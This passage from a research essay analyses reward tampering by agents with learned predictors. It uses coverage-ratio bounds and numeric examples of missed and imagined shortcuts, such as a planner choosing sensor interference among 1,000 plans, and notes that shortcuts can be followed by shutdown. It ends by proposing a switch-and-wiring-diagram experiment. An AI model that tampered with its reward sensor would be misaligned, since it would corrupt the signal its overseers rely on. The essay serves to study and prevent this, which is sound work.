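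| Allowed coverage ratio $c$ | Limit on the error from well-covered situations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.59 |

One can choose the $c$ that gives the smallest total. Suppose a plan has a 5% chance of leading to situations where the ratio is 500, and the ratio is at most 10 everywhere else. Setting $c$ to 10 limits the error to $0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11$. If the plan is certain to lead to those situations, $c$ has to be 500, and the limit is 0.42.

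A perfect training score does not remove the first term. In one of Suwandi's examples, an agent chooses between a safe action, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and an exploratory action, which gives the same reward with probability 0.9. The training data contain only the safe action. The learned predictor gets that action's reward probability exactly right, so $\eta$ is zero, but it assigns the exploratory action only a 0.1 probability of reward. The agent therefore takes the safe action and receives 0.4 less reward per episode, on average, than the exploratory action would give. It never discovers the mistake because it only tests its predictions about the safe action, which are correct.

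In another example, the predictor makes the opposite error. An agent takes 20 actions, each with two options, and then receives a reward of 1 or 0. Every sequence of actions earns the reward with probability 0.5, except for one that earns it with probability 0.25. The predictor gives that sequence a probability of 0.75. A training policy that chose actions at random would try it about once in a million episodes, so the error adds less than a millionth of a bit to the average loss. But a planner that compares all the sequences will choose this one, and its expected reward will be 0.25 instead of 0.5.

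Long horizons make such guarantees harder to obtain. Suwandi shows that no single computable predictor can keep its excess loss below a fixed limit at every horizon if the mixture includes every computable deterministic environment. It may therefore be hard to keep $\eta$ small at the horizons where uncertain tampering becomes worthwhile.

### Missed and imagined shortcuts

None of these theorems is about reward tampering, so what follows is an inference from them. Tampering is likely to have poor coverage because people and programs that collect data usually do the task and leave the sensor alone, and because a particular reward channel may take many bits to describe. The agent would usually recognise its sensor before tampering with it, so the two kinds of rarity could compound.

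**Missed shortcuts.** The earlier five-step tampering plan is worth attempting over 100 steps if its chance of success is above 5.3%. If the ideal mixture assigns it a 20% chance, the attempt is worth 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, and honest work is worth 0.5. The agent keeps working honestly if its learned predictor undervalues the attempt by more than 0.07.

Suppose also that $\eta$ is 0.001 and the predictor is exactly right about honest work. Suwandi's bound then rules out this mistake only if the coverage ratio is at most about 14. The training policy would have to carry out the whole five-step plan in at least about one episode in 14, far more often than most designers would allow.

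A network can also miss a shortcut by forgetting. Suppose that someone flips a switch in one training episode out of 1,000, and that this alone determines a later reward. If the network has forgotten the flip by then, its average prediction loss is only about 0.011 bits per episode higher, so training does little to make it remember.

A predictor may instead expect tampering to increase reward when it doesn't, as in the example of the lever that people pulled only where it worked. Such errors are more likely to affect behaviour when the agent searches through many plans. Suppose that honest work yields a reward of 0.5, and that a planner compares it with 1,000 untried ways to interfere with a sensor, each of which would really yield 0.4. If the predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest predicted reward among the tampering plans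 will be about 0.56 on average. The agent would then tamper and receive 0.4 instead of 0.5. Knowledge-seeking agents that estimate information gain from disagreement between networks are similarly prone to choosing plans that they wrongly expect to be informative.

Trying an imagined shortcut can do harm even when it fails, because the attempt may break the sensor or hurt someone. The predictor could also correctly predict that a shortcut will work but miss what follows, such as a shutdown.

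Experience corrects imagined shortcuts faster than missed ones. An agent that tries an imagined shortcut soon finds that it doesn't increase reward, and the network can use that result as soon as it enters the history. An agent that has missed a real shortcut won't try it on purpose, so the error can last until random exploration or an accident reveals the shortcut. After that, a network that learns from its history may need only one example. Missed shortcuts therefore give designers little lasting protection, and an agent trying an imagined shortcut may discover a real one.

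The bounds describe the worst predictor consistent with a given loss, so they don't imply that learned predictors will get tampering wrong. A network that has learned how light beams and counters work could predict the effect of a thread in the beam even if its training data included no such case, and a network trained on text may have had descriptions of tampering in its data. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether large networks handle new tasks because their training was broad enough to include similar ones, or because their architecture helps them generalise.

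Better coverage would reduce both kinds of error, but Suwandi shows that it has to include the right actions. Adding environments with vulnerable sensors doesn't help if the training policy never tampers with the sensors. If such environments make up 10% of the training episodes, and the policy tampers from start to finish in 10% of those, the coverage ratio for the family as a whole is at most 100. This limits the average value error over the family to about 0.19 when $\eta$ is 0.001.

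More accurate predictions would have benefits in a reward maximiser, but they would also help it tamper successfully. Designs that score predicted states of the world, such as Hibbard's, stand to gain more, because they can reject a tampering plan only if their model predicts that the floor will stay dirty.

### A test that could settle the question

Suwandi suggests testing learned predictors in small artificial worlds with a finite number of environments, simple probabilities and a fixed horizon. A computer can then calculate every coverage ratio exactly, as well as the value of every policy and the best plan. Researchers can therefore compare a network directly with the ideal mixture, which is impossible for random programs.

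To test the inference about tampering, experimenters could give each environment a task and a switch. In some environments the switch would set every later reward to the maximum, and in others it would do nothing. An indirect clue in the early observations, such as a wiring diagram, would show which kind of switch it is. They would then train networks on data in which the switch is never, rarely or often flipped, and run one exact planner with each network and with the ideal mixture.

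The test counts two kinds of mistake. The agent misses a shortcut if it leaves a working switch alone when the ideal planner would flip it, and it imagines a shortcut if it flips a dead switch that the ideal planner would leave alone. If both mistakes become common as coverage gets worse, even in networks with very low average loss, the inference is right for networks of this kind. If networks read the diagram correctly without having seen anyone flip that type of switch, the worst-case bounds are of little use for predicting how they behave.

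The experiment would need two comparisons. The first is with an equally rare action that earns a large reward legitimately, such as opening a hidden chest. If networks make the same mistakes about the chest, the cause is poor coverage in general rather than tampering. The second is with randomly chosen plans. If the predictor overestimates reward much more for the planner's chosen plans than for the random ones, the search is selecting plans that the predictor gets wrong.

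Suwandi cautions that results from a finite set of environments can't certify a universal predictor. They could still show how the mistakes change as the networks, the horizons and the number of environments grow.
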